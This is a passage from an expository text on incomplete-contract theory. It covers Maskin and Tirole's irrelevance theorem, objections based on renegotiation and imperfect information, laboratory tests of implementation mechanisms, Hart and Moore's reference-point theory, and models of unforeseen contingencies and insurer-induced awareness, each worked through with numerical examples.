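No one had to describe the good in advance, but Maskin assumes that a court could recognise the right good afterwards if the buyer complained about what he received.

### The general mechanism

In Maskin and Tirole's own mechanism, the parties must also establish which physical actions are possible. The first version assumes that each party's payoff is the value of the action plus money, and that fines can be as large as necessary. One party, say the seller, lists all the possible actions, gives both parties' payoffs from each, and supplies the deciphering key. If the buyer accepts the seller's account, they carry out whatever the number-based contract prescribes for those payoffs. If he challenges any part of it, the seller pays him a large penalty and they test his challenge.

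The buyer can easily test the seller's list of actions by pointing to a possible action that she left out or an impossible one that she included, and a court can check whether he is right. To test the seller's report of her payoffs, the buyer offers her a choice between an action and some cash. If she claimed that the action was worth 30 to her and he thinks it is worth more, he offers her 31 to give it up. If she keeps the action, she reveals that she lied.

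The seller might also misreport the buyer's payoffs so that the contract gives him less. He can correct her by announcing his own payoffs, and she can test his announcement the same way he would test hers. The contract is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither party can do better than it prescribes unless the other does worse. So if the seller can't push the buyer below what he was promised, she can't get more than she was promised.

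The theorem requires an outcome, such as not trading, that the parties can describe in advance and that both like less than what the contract would give them. It doesn't need unlimited fines or such simple payoffs. One party now proposes a list of actions and a game for choosing among them. The other can challenge the proposal by showing that the list is wrong, or by proving mathematically that the game could end with payoffs other than the agreed ones. A successful challenger chooses the outcome, while a failed challenge leaves both parties with something worse than the ordinary no-trade outcome.

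Maskin and Tirole prove that a suitable game always exists under these conditions, using a result that John Moore and Rafael Repullo published in 1988. The result depends on preference reversal. If someone's payoffs differ between two states by more than a change of scale, there must be a pair of options that the person would rank one way in the first state and the other way in the second. The offer of the good at 80 worked because a buyer who values it at 60 prefers no trade and a buyer who values it at 100 prefers to buy. The game includes such a pair, and the person's choice between the two options shows which state occurred.

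Listing every possible action could take a lot of work, even after the event. Maskin and Tirole therefore add a preliminary round in which the seller proposes one action and one payment. The buyer can accept, or he can pay a small fee to start the full mechanism, which he will do if the proposal gives him noticeably less than the mechanism would. The seller knows this, so she proposes almost exactly what the full mechanism would have produced, and the buyer accepts without starting it.

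### When it matters what the event is

A contract based only on payoffs can't distinguish the ash case from the sulphur case, because both have the same payoffs. This does harm only if the owners would have wanted to treat the two cases differently.

Maskin and Tirole call two states θ and θ′ equivalent if each party's payoffs are the same in both after relabelling the actions and changing the scale. More exactly, there must be a one-to-one matching π between the physical actions *x* in the two states, and numbers α<sub>i</sub> > 0 and β<sub>i</sub>, such that for each party *i*

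*u*<sub>i</sub><sup>θ</sup>(*x*, *y*<sub>i</sub>) = α<sub>i</sub> *u*<sub>i</sub><sup>θ′</sup>(π(*x*), *y*<sub>i</sub>) + β<sub>i</sub>.

Adding 3 to all of a person's utilities, or doubling them, doesn't change any choice that person would make, even between gambles. If each party's utilities in two states differ only by such a change of scale, the states are equivalent. The parties would play any game the same way in both, so no mechanism could reveal which state had occurred. A contract is welfare-neutral if it gives each party the same utility in equivalent states, after adjusting for that change of scale. The irrelevance theorem covers only welfare-neutral contracts.

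The owners might want to treat equivalent states differently, either to insure each other or to reward an investment that made one of the states more likely. Maskin and Tirole therefore state two conditions that remove these reasons.

The condition about insurance is that the ratio of the parties' marginal utilities of money is the same in equivalent states (α<sub>1</sub> = α<sub>2</sub>). An extra dollar may be worth more in one state than in the other, but the factor must be the same for both parties. They then gain nothing by agreeing that one party will pay the other in one state and be paid back in the other state. Risk-neutral parties always meet this condition, and some risk-averse parties do too.

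The investment condition is that effort is "unidentified", meaning that if the parties know that one of two equivalent states has occurred, they learn nothing about how much anyone invested by finding out which one it was.

If both conditions hold, any complete contract has a welfare-neutral substitute with the same expected payoffs. The proof works by averaging. Suppose a contract would pay the mine 66 in the ash case and 48 in the sulphur case, and that neither owner minds risk. Ash is twice as likely as sulphur, so the average payment is ⅔ × 66 + ⅓ × 48 = 60. A contract that pays 60 in both cases gives each owner the same expected payoff, and the owners don't have to mention ash or sulphur. But suppose the mine's owner could make sulphur rarer relative to ash by digging more carefully. The original contract would reward her for this, and a flat payment of 60 would not. (If the parties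 dislike risk, the substitute contract holds a lottery between the two original outcomes, with the same odds in both states.)

### Insurance, shirking and the color of a widget

Maskin and Tirole give their own examples of how the theorem can fail. In one of them, Ann and Ben, who both dislike risk, face opposite shocks to their wealth. There are two equally likely states. In one, Ann loses an amount δ and Ben gains it, and in the other, Ben loses δ and Ann gains it. In either state they can take a hedging action, which cancels the shocks, or a gambling action, which doubles them.

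Someone who ends up with an amount *c* has utility −e<sup>−*c*</sup>. With δ = ½, hedging gives each party a utility of −1, while gambling gives the loser about −2.72 and the winner about −0.37. Before they know who will lose, both would like to commit to hedging, and they could if they were able to describe the two actions in advance.

If Ann and Ben can't describe the two actions in advance, the contract can refer only to "the action Ann prefers" or "the action Ben prefers". Each of them prefers hedging after losing and gambling after winning. A rule that always follows Ann's preference leads to gambling half the time, and gives Ann about −0.68 on average and Ben about −1.86. If they toss a coin to decide whose preference to follow, each gets about −1.27 on average, which is still worse than the −1 from hedging. A mechanism can't reveal who has lost, because with this kind of utility a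 person's wealth doesn't affect which gambles they would accept. The example violates the condition about marginal utilities, since an extra dollar is worth more to whoever has lost.

In another example, a worker can work or shirk before the parties choose an action. Different actions are available in the two cases, but the payoffs follow the same pattern. The worker's payoffs below include the cost of effort.

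| | Employer's payoff | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Worked, better action | 5 | 4 |
| Worked, worse action | 3 | 1 |
| Shirked, better action | 2 | 5 |
| Shirked, worse action | 0 | 2 |

If the contract could name the actions, it would prescribe the better one after work and the worse one after shirking. The worker would get 4 from working and 2 from shirking, and would work. If the contract can't name the actions, it can only prescribe "the better action", which applies in both cases. The worker then gets 4 from working and 5 from shirking, and shirks, which leaves the employer with 2 instead of 5. Prescribing the worse action in both cases doesn't help, because the worker would then get 1 from working and 2 from shirking.

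In the simplest example, a worker makes a widget for an employer. Working raises the chance that the widget is high quality but doesn't guarantee it. The widget comes out blue if the worker works and red if the worker shirks, though nobody cares about the color for its own sake. If the parties can mention colors in the contract, the employer can promise a fixed payment for a blue widget and nothing for a red one. A worker who works then gets the payment for certain, whatever the quality.

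If the parties can't foresee the colors, the pay has to depend on quality. Suppose the effort costs the worker 10 and raises the chance of high quality from 40% to 80%. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, high quality must pay at least 25 more than low quality, because 0.4 × 25 = 10. Even a worker who makes the effort then has a one-in-five chance of the lower payment. The worker dislikes this risk, and a contract that mentioned colors would have avoided it.

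Tirole treats the inability to name events as a loss of information. Suppose a person's income will be low in one of two events, and nobody knows which one. An insurance policy that pays out in only one of them is useless, since it is as likely to pay when income is high as when it is low. Economists already had models of what people lose when their information is poor, so Tirole doubts that such cases require a new theory of contracts.

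Maskin and Tirole accept that welfare-neutrality is a substantial assumption. It fails, for example, in the textbook model where an employee's pay depends on the employer's profit, because profit already made usually has no effect on what the employer would choose next. The parties to such a contract have to be able to describe profit in advance. But virtually all the incomplete-contract models they knew of satisfied their two conditions. Maskin and Tirole were mainly criticising the justification used in those models for leaving things out of contracts.

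### What the theorem does not claim

The theorem doesn't make unverifiable facts verifiable. A court that runs the challenge game sees only whether the buyer accepts an offer, and still can't measure what the good is worth to him. The game works because that value still affects his choice. By then, the seller's research spending no longer affects what anybody would accept, so no such offer could reveal it directly. Tirole gives the similar example of an employee's past services to a firm, if nobody measured them and they don't affect future payoffs.

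For this reason, Maskin stresses that the parties may still do worse than they would with a fully contingent contract. If the widget had no telltale color, the worker would have to bear some risk whether or not the parties could describe everything in advance, because the court could not tell hard work from good luck. As the theorem claims, the parties would lose nothing by being unable to describe future events, but they would still be better off if the court could observe effort. In Maskin's own model, the mechanism achieves the best possible result partly because each level of spending leads to a definite value or cost. He notes that the parties would ordinarily fall short of that result if the outcomes of spending were random.

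The theorem also assumes that the parties can forecast their payoffs, which means knowing which sets of payoffs are possible, how likely each one is, and how their investments affect those probabilities. Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties make the same forecast, though they conjecture that the theorem would hold even if the parties disagreed. If the plant's owner had never imagined that coal could cause him trouble, his contract might have no entry for the payoffs that followed, and the theorem would not apply to him.

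The theorem also depends on what each party knows about the other. Maskin and Tirole assume that both learn the state before they trade, so the seller knows that a report of 60 is false. Kunimoto (2010) shows in *Indescribability and its irrelevance for contractual incompleteness* that the theorem still holds if the parties have private information when they trade but had none when they signed the contract. If they have private information at both stages, being unable to describe events can make them worse off.

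The challenge game needs two parties with opposing interests. Alice, the agent in the game of Chicken who bound herself to dare, has no partner who would gain by exposing a false report. She could bind herself to take "option 1" and leave the details until later. But she would then have to supply the deciphering key herself, at a time when she may want to back out.

Maskin and Tirole use their mechanisms to find out what rational parties could achieve, and don't recommend that anyone adopt them. The mechanisms are complicated because they have to work in very general conditions. Hart and Moore replied in the same issue of the journal with *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), which offers a rigorous basis for incomplete contracts. It assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk, can't use third parties and can always renegotiate. Hart later wrote that he was not very comfortable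 with such strong assumptions, but he also knows of no real contract that contains a mechanism like Maskin and Tirole's. Maskin and Tirole concluded that economists who want to attribute gaps in contracts to unforeseen events should assume less rational parties, and they admitted that their profession had made little progress in modelling such parties.

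## Does that answer survive renegotiation, imperfect information and tests on people?

In Maskin and Tirole's challenge game, the buyer reports honestly because a lie would bring a challenge and a fine. The threat is credible only if the parties cannot cancel the penalties and each knows what the good is worth and knows that the other knows it. Each must also trust the other to act in their own financial interest. Economists have criticized each of these assumptions, first in theory and later in laboratory experiments.

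### Cancelling the fine

In the earlier example, honest reports gave the buyer 40 and the seller 20. If she challenged his report and he refused her offer, each lost 50, because she owed an outsider 100 and they didn't trade.

Suppose the buyer and seller can cancel the contract at that point, before the outsider collects anything. They save the fine of 100 and can still make a trade worth 60, so they have 160 to share. An equal split moves each from −50 to 30. A buyer who has lied will therefore refuse the seller's offer, since accepting it would leave him with −30. The seller will now challenge honest reports too, because she gets 30 by challenging and only 20 by letting one stand.

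Whatever the buyer reports, each party ends up with 30, half the gain from trade. They would have got the same without a contract, so the hold-up problem returns.

The contract could give the outsider a firm right to the fine. The seller might then secretly arrange for the outsider to pay her back, so a false challenge would cost her little. Hart is not convinced by this objection, because the contract could declare such side deals illicit, and it is unclear who would then enforce them.

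Renegotiation also damages contracts that contain no fines. In Tirole's research contract, a sponsor promises a research unit 60% of the value of a technique worth $10 million. If the technique works, the sponsor can still refuse it, as though the research had failed. Both sides know its value, so they make a new deal that splits it equally, and the sponsor pays $5 million instead of $6 million.

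A promise of less than half fails too. If the contract gives the unit 30%, the unit can offer a useless technique, wait for the sponsor to refuse it, and then sell the good one for half its value. More elaborate contracts can hold the unit's share below half, but Tirole proves that none can raise it above half, even with an outsider's help. The sponsor can always act as if there had been no innovation, and the contract provides no way to detect this because nobody could describe the innovation in advance.

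To calculate the loss, suppose that a probability *e* of success requires effort that costs the unit 5*e*² million dollars. The unit then chooses a probability equal to its share of the value. The expected joint gain is $4.2 million (6 − 1.8) with a 60% share and $3.75 million (5 − 1.25) with a 50% share. If the parties want the unit to have more than half, they gain nothing by writing a contract, because bargaining without one already gives it half.

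### One useful widget among many

The research unit's effort benefits the sponsor. An investment that mainly benefits the investor is usually easier to protect. For example, a seller who has agreed a fixed price keeps everything she saves by cutting her costs. But in 1999 Ilya Segal, and Hart and Moore in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, showed that renegotiation can stop contracts from protecting these investments too if there are many goods the parties might trade.

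Suppose there are *n* widgets that look alike beforehand, and only one will turn out to be worth trading. The seller can invest to lower the cost of making that widget, but must do so before anyone knows which it is. If the contract names a widget and a price, it has one chance in *n* of naming the right widget, and then she keeps all of her saving. Otherwise, she and the buyer renegotiate and she keeps half. On average she keeps ½ + 1/(2*n*) of the saving, which is 75% with two widgets, 55% with ten and 50.5% with a hundred. Without a contract she would keep 50%.

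The contract could instead fix a price of, say, 70 and let one party choose the widget later.

| Widget | Value to the buyer | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 100 | 40 |
| A cheap imitation | 20 | 20 |
| A gold-plated version | 120 | 120 |

With only two widgets, the parties can still reach the best outcome. Suppose the wrong widget is the cheap imitation and the buyer chooses which one to order. He gains 30 from the right one. If he orders the imitation, he loses 50 and recovers only 30 by renegotiating. He therefore orders the right one, and the seller keeps everything she saves on its cost. If the wrong widget is the gold-plated version, the parties should let the seller choose, since she would lose money by making it. They only need to know beforehand which kind of wrong widget to expect.

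When all three widgets exist, neither party can be trusted with the choice. The buyer would order the gold-plated version, which is worth 50 more to him than its price, and collect another 30 for agreeing to switch. The seller would deliver the imitation and do equally well. Either way they renegotiate, so the seller keeps only half of what she saves. Segal proved, as did Hart and Moore, that in their models the gain from even the best possible mechanism, compared with having no contract, shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

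These models answer Maskin and Tirole by showing that rational parties may write very incomplete contracts. This result does not depend on a failure of foresight, because the parties in the models know all the possible payoffs and their probabilities.

### Random fines

These results rest on the assumptions that made Hart uncomfortable, including that the parties are indifferent to risk and can't use an outsider. Maskin and Tirole replied that if at least one party dislikes risk, a lottery can replace the outsider. For example, the contract could require a coin toss after a failed challenge, with the loser paying the winner a large sum. The money stays between the two parties, but anyone who dislikes risk still suffers. With the utility function in the earlier example of Ann and Ben, an even chance of winning or losing 2 is as bad as a certain loss of about 1.3.

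Once the coin has landed, the winner has no reason to give the money back, so the parties won't cancel the payment. But both would like to cancel the toss itself, so it has to happen before they get the chance. A fair coin toss is no punishment to someone who is indifferent to risk, so the random fine is probably a better answer for individuals and small firms than for large companies.

Maskin and Tirole also suspect that rational parties could bar renegotiation if they wanted to. Schwartz and Watson reported that courts won't enforce a clause against it, but legislators could change that. The parties may also be able to prevent renegotiation through timing. If a caterer must deliver a wedding cake by noon, the contract could have the mechanism finish too close to noon for them to make another deal. The renegotiation objection is strongest for trades without a clear deadline.

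### Small doubts about what the other side knows

The challenge game also assumes that the good's value is common knowledge, meaning that the buyer and seller both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) proved in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* that truthful reporting can fail under arbitrarily small departures from common knowledge.

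In their example, a good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer, costs nothing to produce, and should sell for what it is worth. The buyer announces "high" and pays 14, or "low" and pays 10. The seller may challenge an announcement of "low". The buyer then pays an outsider a fine of 9 and can buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the 9 and the 6. If the buyer refuses, the seller must also pay the outsider 9, and a lottery gives the buyer and the seller an even chance of getting the good.

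This works when both parties know the value. A buyer who has lied about a good worth 14 accepts the offer, because 14 − 6 = 8 is more than the 7 he expects from the lottery. After the fine he ends up with −1, whereas honesty would have given him 0. If the good is worth 10, he refuses the offer, because 10 − 6 = 4 is less than the 5 he expects from the lottery. The seller would then lose 4 on average by challenging, so she accepts the honest report and takes the 10.

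Now suppose each party sees only a private signal of the value. The seller's signal is wrong about 1% of the time, and the buyer's is wrong much less often. If the two values are equally likely and the seller's signal is high while the buyer's is low, the odds are 200 to 1 that the buyer's signal is correct.

If buyers always reported their signals honestly, a buyer with a high signal could gain by announcing "low". The seller, who has also seen a high signal, would trust his report and conclude that her own signal was wrong. She would expect him to refuse her offer, so she wouldn't challenge him, and he would get a good worth 14 for 10. Buyers therefore can't all be honest in equilibrium. Better information doesn't help, because if the seller's error rate falls to one in a million, the odds in favor of the buyer's signal rise to two million to one.

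The example depends on the buyer's signal being much more accurate than the seller's, but the general result covers every rule that lacks a property called Maskin monotonicity. If a monotonic rule picks an outcome in one state, it must also pick that outcome in any other state where nobody ranks it lower against the alternatives. For example, if the rule picks trade at a price of 10 when the good is worth 10, it must keep that price when the value rises to 14, because the buyer likes the trade more and the seller likes it just as much as before. Contracts that reward a seller for improving a good usually need a price that rises with the value, which breaks monotonicity.

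Aghion and colleagues also prove that any mechanism for such a rule has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small disturbance. This second result is less damaging in practice, since people may never play the bad equilibrium. They add that ownership can help when the parties have private information at the time of trade, because the owner of an asset has something to fall back on. In their model, this fallback makes nearly efficient investment possible where a contract without it fails.

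Later mechanisms are more robust. In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (2023), Yi-Chun Chen, Richard Holden and colleagues designed a two-stage mechanism in which the parties report simultaneously. It tolerates small amounts of uncertainty about the state and performed well in their laboratory tests.

### Buyers who lie out of fear

A different team led by Philippe Aghion had tested the older mechanism on students at the University of Melbourne. The main experiment in Aghion, Fehr and colleagues' *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* had 348 participants, half of them buyers and half sellers. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer met a new seller and the computer picked a container worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. The buyer and seller each saw a ball drawn from it. In the rounds with perfect information, a red ball always meant 70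 and a blue ball always meant 20.

The buyer announced a value and paid half of it, unless the seller challenged him. If she did, he paid a fine of 25 and was offered the container at a new price. The price was 75 if he had announced 70, and 25 if he had announced 20. If he accepted, the seller received the price and the fine. If he refused, there was no trade and she also paid 25. When the container was worth 70, an honest buyer therefore earned 35, while a buyer who lied earned 60 if the seller didn't challenge him and 20 if she did.

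The later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93% of lies and only 4% of honest announcements of 70, and buyers who had lied accepted the offer more than 90% of the time. But buyers with a container worth 70 lied 31% of the time overall, and about a quarter of the time in the last few rounds. Across all rounds with perfect information, 38% of buyers never lied and 11% lied every time.

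To find out why, the economists ran further sessions with 90 people and paid them for accurate predictions of what sellers would do. The payoffs below are for a container worth 70 and follow from the challenge rates and the rules of the game.

| | Chance of a challenge after honesty | Chance of a challenge after a lie | Average payoff from honesty | Average payoff from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
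| What sellers did | 9% | 85% | 29.5 | 26.0 |
| What buyers expected | 30% | 59% | 16.8 | 36.5 |

An honest buyer loses 25 if the seller challenges them, and buyers greatly overestimated the chance of this. In most cases, even buyers who told the truth believed that lying would have paid better, so apparently many of them told the truth because they preferred to be honest. Buyers who habitually lied never found out how sellers treat an honest announcement of 70, so they had no chance to correct their overestimate.

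Small doubts increased both lying and challenges to honest reports. Buyers with a red ball lied 46% of the time when one ball in 20 was the wrong color, and 52% when two in 20 were. Signals that were right 99% of the time led to about as much lying as signals that were right 95% of the time. Here both sides' signals were equally accurate, which gives sellers a reason to challenge honest reports. If buyers are honest, a buyer who saw a blue ball will take a challenge as evidence that the seller saw a red one. He then values the container at 45 on average and accepts it at 25. A seller who expects this would challenge him even if she also saw a blue ball. Such false challenges rose from about 5% to about 20%.

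Aghion and colleagues then changed the rules so that sellers could not challenge an announcement of 70. In the second half of these sessions, lying fell to 7% with perfect information and to 27% when two balls in 20 were wrong. This supports the idea that fear caused most of the lies under perfect information. However, the simpler game works only when one party's report matters, so it would not work for the price formula in the previous section, which needs honest reports from both the buyer and the seller.

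Maskin raised an objection to the experiment that the economists accept as important. Parties who design their own contract can discuss how they will play it, which might give the buyer more confidence in the seller. The students were playing with strangers, in a game somebody else had written.

### Retaliation

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, tested a mechanism on the hold-up problem itself. A seller could make a costly effort to raise the good's value, and the buyer then reported that value. In theory, the mechanism produces complete honesty and high effort, but in the experiment it often produced neither. Buyers typically reported slightly less than the true value. Sellers rarely challenged these small lies, and when they did, buyers usually refused the offer that followed. Overall, buyers refused 80% of offers, and each refusal left both sides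 with large fines and no trade.

A buyer who tells a small lie gives up little by retaliating against a seller who challenges it. Suppose that after a challenge, which gets the buyer fined, the seller offers the good at 5 more than the reported value. A buyer who reports 100 for a good worth 200 gives up 95 by refusing. A buyer who reports 190 gives up only 5, and his refusal imposes a heavy fine on the seller. Sellers expect this and don't challenge small lies. Two weeks before the experiment, the participants had filled in a questionnaire about their readiness to return unkindness, and the buyers who scored high told more of these lies.

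The Melbourne container experiment was designed to avoid this problem. To retaliate, a buyer caught lying had to give up 60 cents of his own money for every dollar he took from the seller. Estimates based on Fehr and colleagues' data suggest that people will give up only 17 to 46 cents per dollar. An AI agent won't necessarily retaliate at its own expense, but a person who contracts with it might.

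With smaller fines, buyers still refused 65% of the offers that followed small lies, and only 34.5% of reports were truthful. Some buyers told very large lies instead, because they expected a challenge whatever they said and wanted the lowest possible price afterwards. When pairs could choose whether to use the mechanism, only 36% kept it, and only 35% kept a version that gave buyers a larger share of the gains.

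The published version of the study, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), gives more reason for optimism. It used a theory of retaliation to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency. The experiments are therefore evidence against particular mechanisms, but better ones might still work.

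If so, it is strange that nobody seems to use them. Maskin asked in 2002 why "the market for institutions" had not supplied them. Hart doubts the explanation is that judges might misunderstand such contracts or refuse to enforce them. He argues that there are many smart judges, who should have come to accept these contracts if the contracts were the solution, and that he saw no movement in that direction in the eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's article. He concludes that the parties are not fully rational, which he finds unfortunate because there are perhaps infinitely many ways to model a lack of rationality and only one way to model rationality.

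### Contracts as reference points

Hart and Moore chose one of those ways in 2008. They assume that a contract signed in a competitive market seems fair to both sides and defines what each will later feel entitled to. If the contract leaves something to one party's discretion, the other hopes for the best outcome it allows and resents getting less. An aggrieved party then "shades" by performing badly in ways no court can punish, while keeping to the letter of the contract. A seller might deliver slightly inferior work, or a buyer might withhold information that would make the seller's job easier.

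Suppose a widget is worth 20 to the buyer. There is an 80% chance that it will cost the seller 10 to make and a 20% chance that it will cost 16. Both will see the cost, but a court can't verify it, and either of them can refuse to trade. The buyer considers two contracts. A flexible one lets him pick any price from 10 to 16 once he knows the cost. A rigid one fixes the price at 10, so they won't trade if the cost is 16.

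Under the flexible contract, the buyer pays 10 when the cost is 10. The seller knows he could have paid 16, so she feels cheated of 6. If she shades by half her grievance, he loses 3.

| | Buyer's gain if the cost is 10 | Buyer's gain if the cost is 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible price | 7 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Fixed price | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |

The buyer prefers the fixed price, even though it sometimes prevents a worthwhile trade. He would prefer the flexible contract if the chance of a high cost were above 3/7 (about 43%). Paying the seller more to keep her happy doesn't help him, because each extra dollar reduces the shading by only 50 cents.

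In this theory, a clever mechanism can't remove the problem, because any mechanism that gives the parties choices, even one as simple as the flexible contract, also gives them something to resent. The theory also suggests why employment contracts typically fix the wage and let the employer choose the tasks, since the two sides then have only the tasks to argue about.

Hart tested the theory with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder. In his simplified account, each buyer chose a flexible or a fixed-price contract, and two sellers competed for it in an auction that pushed the lowest price down to about 10. After trading, the seller could shade, which meant paying a small amount to inflict a large loss on the buyer. If sellers cared only about money, they would never shade, and buyers should always choose the flexible contract. But buyers often chose the fixed price, and earned more when they did.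 Sellers with flexible contracts shaded a good deal when the production cost was low, even though buyers offered them more than 10. Sellers with fixed-price contracts rarely shaded, although they made almost no profit.

A later experiment let the parties talk and renegotiate. Flexible contracts worked better when buyers could explain in advance how they would set the price, but the trade-off between flexible and fixed-price contracts remained. Renegotiation made fixed-price contracts more attractive because the parties could trade at a new price when the cost was high, though with some shading. Hart also mentions a study by other economists in which flexible contracts did better than rigid ones once people could communicate freely after learning the circumstances. Grievances may therefore matter less when the parties can communicate freely.

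The same idea may explain why contracts leave out events that are easy to foresee and describe. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, point out that few contracts in 2020 had clauses for a pandemic, and they knew of no evidence that parties had since hurried to add them. They argue that a clause about one event can make it harder to negotiate about another.

Suppose a contract says that in a pandemic the seller will supply an extra part for 35. A flood then makes the part necessary. It is worth 60 to the buyer and costs the seller 30. Without the pandemic clause, both might consider it fair to split the gain equally, at a price of 45. With the clause, the buyer can argue that 35 is the proper price in an emergency, while the seller still expects 45. At any price from 35 to 45, their disappointments add up to 10, and if each shades by half of their disappointment, they lose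 5 in total.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart show that if the parties already agree on how to divide the gains from a new deal, they are strictly better off leaving the clause out. If they disagree, the clause may be worth having because it leaves them less to argue about when a pandemic comes. The experiments support the assumption that disappointed people shade, but they did not test whether a clause about one event makes negotiations about another more contentious.

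## What if the parties cannot forecast even their payoffs?

Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem does not cover parties who cannot forecast their payoffs, and in 2002 Maskin thought that nobody had yet developed a useful model of such parties. Economists have since built several models, though some still assume more ability to forecast payoffs than they appear to.

Not every unforeseen event calls for a new model. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes a commuter choosing a route to work. The commuter never thinks of most possible causes of delay, such as construction or ambulance traffic. This doesn't matter if they have a good estimate of how long each route takes, which is the situation the theorem assumes.

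By contrast, when two firms choose between a one-year and a ten-year contract, their choice depends on how much they think they have failed to consider. A firm that had thought of every distant surprise and given each a probability of zero would see no advantage in the shorter contract. Dekel and colleagues distinguish giving an event zero probability from never having thought of it by telling someone that the event "might or might not happen". This is uninformative to anyone who has already considered the event, so if it changes the person's decision, they had not thought of it.

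### Paying to keep options open

The economist David Kreps proposed looking at how much people will give up to avoid committing themselves. Suppose a diner must choose a restaurant today for a dinner several months away. One serves only fish, one only steak, and one both. A diner who knew which dish they would want would lose nothing by choosing the restaurant that served only that dish, so a diner who pays extra for the longer menu must expect that their tastes might change, even if they can't say what would change them.

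Kreps proved in 1979 that if a person's choices among menus satisfy some fairly weak conditions, the person acts as if they valued each menu *x* at

*V*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*s*∈*S*</sub> max<sub>*b*∈*x*</sub> *U*(*b*, *s*).

Here *b* is a dish, *s* is a possible future taste, and *U*(*b*, *s*) is how much the diner would enjoy the dish with that taste. The formula takes the value of the best available dish for each taste and adds these values up. Suppose there are two possible tastes, each favoring a different dish, and the diner's favorite is worth 10 and the other dish 4. A menu with only one of the dishes scores 10 + 4 = 14, and a menu with both scores 10 + 10 = 20. Kreps derived the list of tastes from the diner's choices between menus, without assuming that the diner had such a list in mind. In 1992 he reinterpreted the result as a model of unforeseen contingencies.

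But different lists can explain the same choices. Suppose a diner prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Each list below contains three possible tastes.

| | Value under the three tastes, first list | Value under the three tastes, second list |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Steak | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Pasta | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes score 1, 2 and 3 under the first list and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. The ranking is the same, so both lists fit the diner's choices, and an economist can't tell from those choices which possibilities the diner has in mind.

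Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* solves this problem by allowing menus to include lotteries. Suppose a menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and pasta, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between fish and steak. With the first list, the new option leaves the menu's score at 2. With the second list, it raises the score from 4.5 to 5, because a diner with the middle taste values the new option at 1.5 and the others at only 1. The diner's willingness to pay for the new option therefore shows which list is right.

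Dekel and colleagues prove that such choices determine essentially one list, provided the diner later chooses among lotteries according to expected utility. The size of the list then measures how uncertain the diner is about the future. Their version also covers people who sometimes prefer fewer options, such as a dieter who avoids restaurants that serve dessert, or Alice, who gains in the game of Chicken by ruling out a swerve.

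### Has the diner foreseen everything that matters?

The diner can't say what might happen before dinner, but the formula describes someone with a complete list of possible future tastes and the value of every dish under each. A person who really had such a list would have foreseen everything that affected their welfare. Dekel and colleagues raise this objection themselves but do not take a side.

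If the diner has the list in mind, they can foresee their payoffs without foreseeing the events behind them, and Maskin and Tirole could write them a contract based on those payoffs. But the list may only be an economist's way of summarising the diner's choices. In that case the diner doesn't know the payoffs and couldn't put them into a contract, so the irrelevance theorem would not apply. The diner would make the same choices either way, so we can't tell from those choices whether they have the list in mind.

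The 1998 survey compares this with an earlier dispute about probability. Leonard Savage had shown that people whose choices satisfy certain conditions act as if they assigned a probability to every event. Daniel Ellsberg then described plausible choices that no set of probabilities could explain, so economists knew what a different theory needed to do. By 1998, nobody had found a similar example for unforeseen contingencies.

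The formula is also of limited practical use in contract theory. It describes one person, whereas a contract needs at least two. It also doesn't determine how likely each taste is, because making a taste twice as likely has the same effect on the total as doubling the value of every dish under that taste.

### When does an insurer mention a risk?

In another group of models, one party knows about an event that the other has never thought of. *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) describes an insurer who knows every way a property could be damaged and an owner who knows only some of them. The owner doesn't suspect that the insurer knows more. If the contract mentions a risk that is new to her, she becomes aware of it but has to guess how likely it is.

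Suppose the property is worth 1,000 and will certainly suffer one of two losses: 100 with probability 99%, or 900 with probability 1%. The owner has thought only of the smaller one. The insurer can offer to cover that loss for a premium of 100, which she will accept because she thinks the loss is certain. On average, the insurer pays out 99 and makes a profit of 1. If the larger loss occurs, the owner discovers that her policy doesn't cover it.

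The insurer could instead offer to cover both losses. The owner has no data on the larger one, but she can reason that the insurer wouldn't offer a policy that lost money. Suppose she concludes that the larger loss has a 99% chance. In the model, her utility is the square root of her remaining wealth. Without insurance, she expects 0.01 × √900 + 0.99 × √100 = 10.2, the same as having about 104 for certain, so she will pay a premium of 896. The insurer expects to pay out only 108, so it expects a profit of 788.

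This belief should puzzle the owner, because if the larger loss were so likely, the insurer could have made far more money by not mentioning it. Filiz-Ozbay therefore also requires that, given what the owner now believes, no other offer would have earned the insurer more, including one that left her unaware of the larger loss.

| Owner's estimate of the chance of the larger loss | Premium for covering both | Insurer's real profit | Profit she thinks it makes | Profit she thinks silence would have made |
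|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 896 | 788 | 4 | 99 |
| 75% | 775 | 667 | 75 | 75 |

The first row fails the test, and the second just passes. On these numbers, the owner can't consistently put the chance of the larger loss above 75%. That protects her from the worst offer, but she may still pay about seven times what the cover costs.

Filiz-Ozbay proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the insurer says nothing new, and that sometimes only equilibria of this kind pass the test. In one example, the property is worth 10, and the owner knows about a loss of 8.79 but not about a loss of 9, which is 99 times as likely. The insurer can collect a premium of 8.79 and pay nothing 99% of the time.

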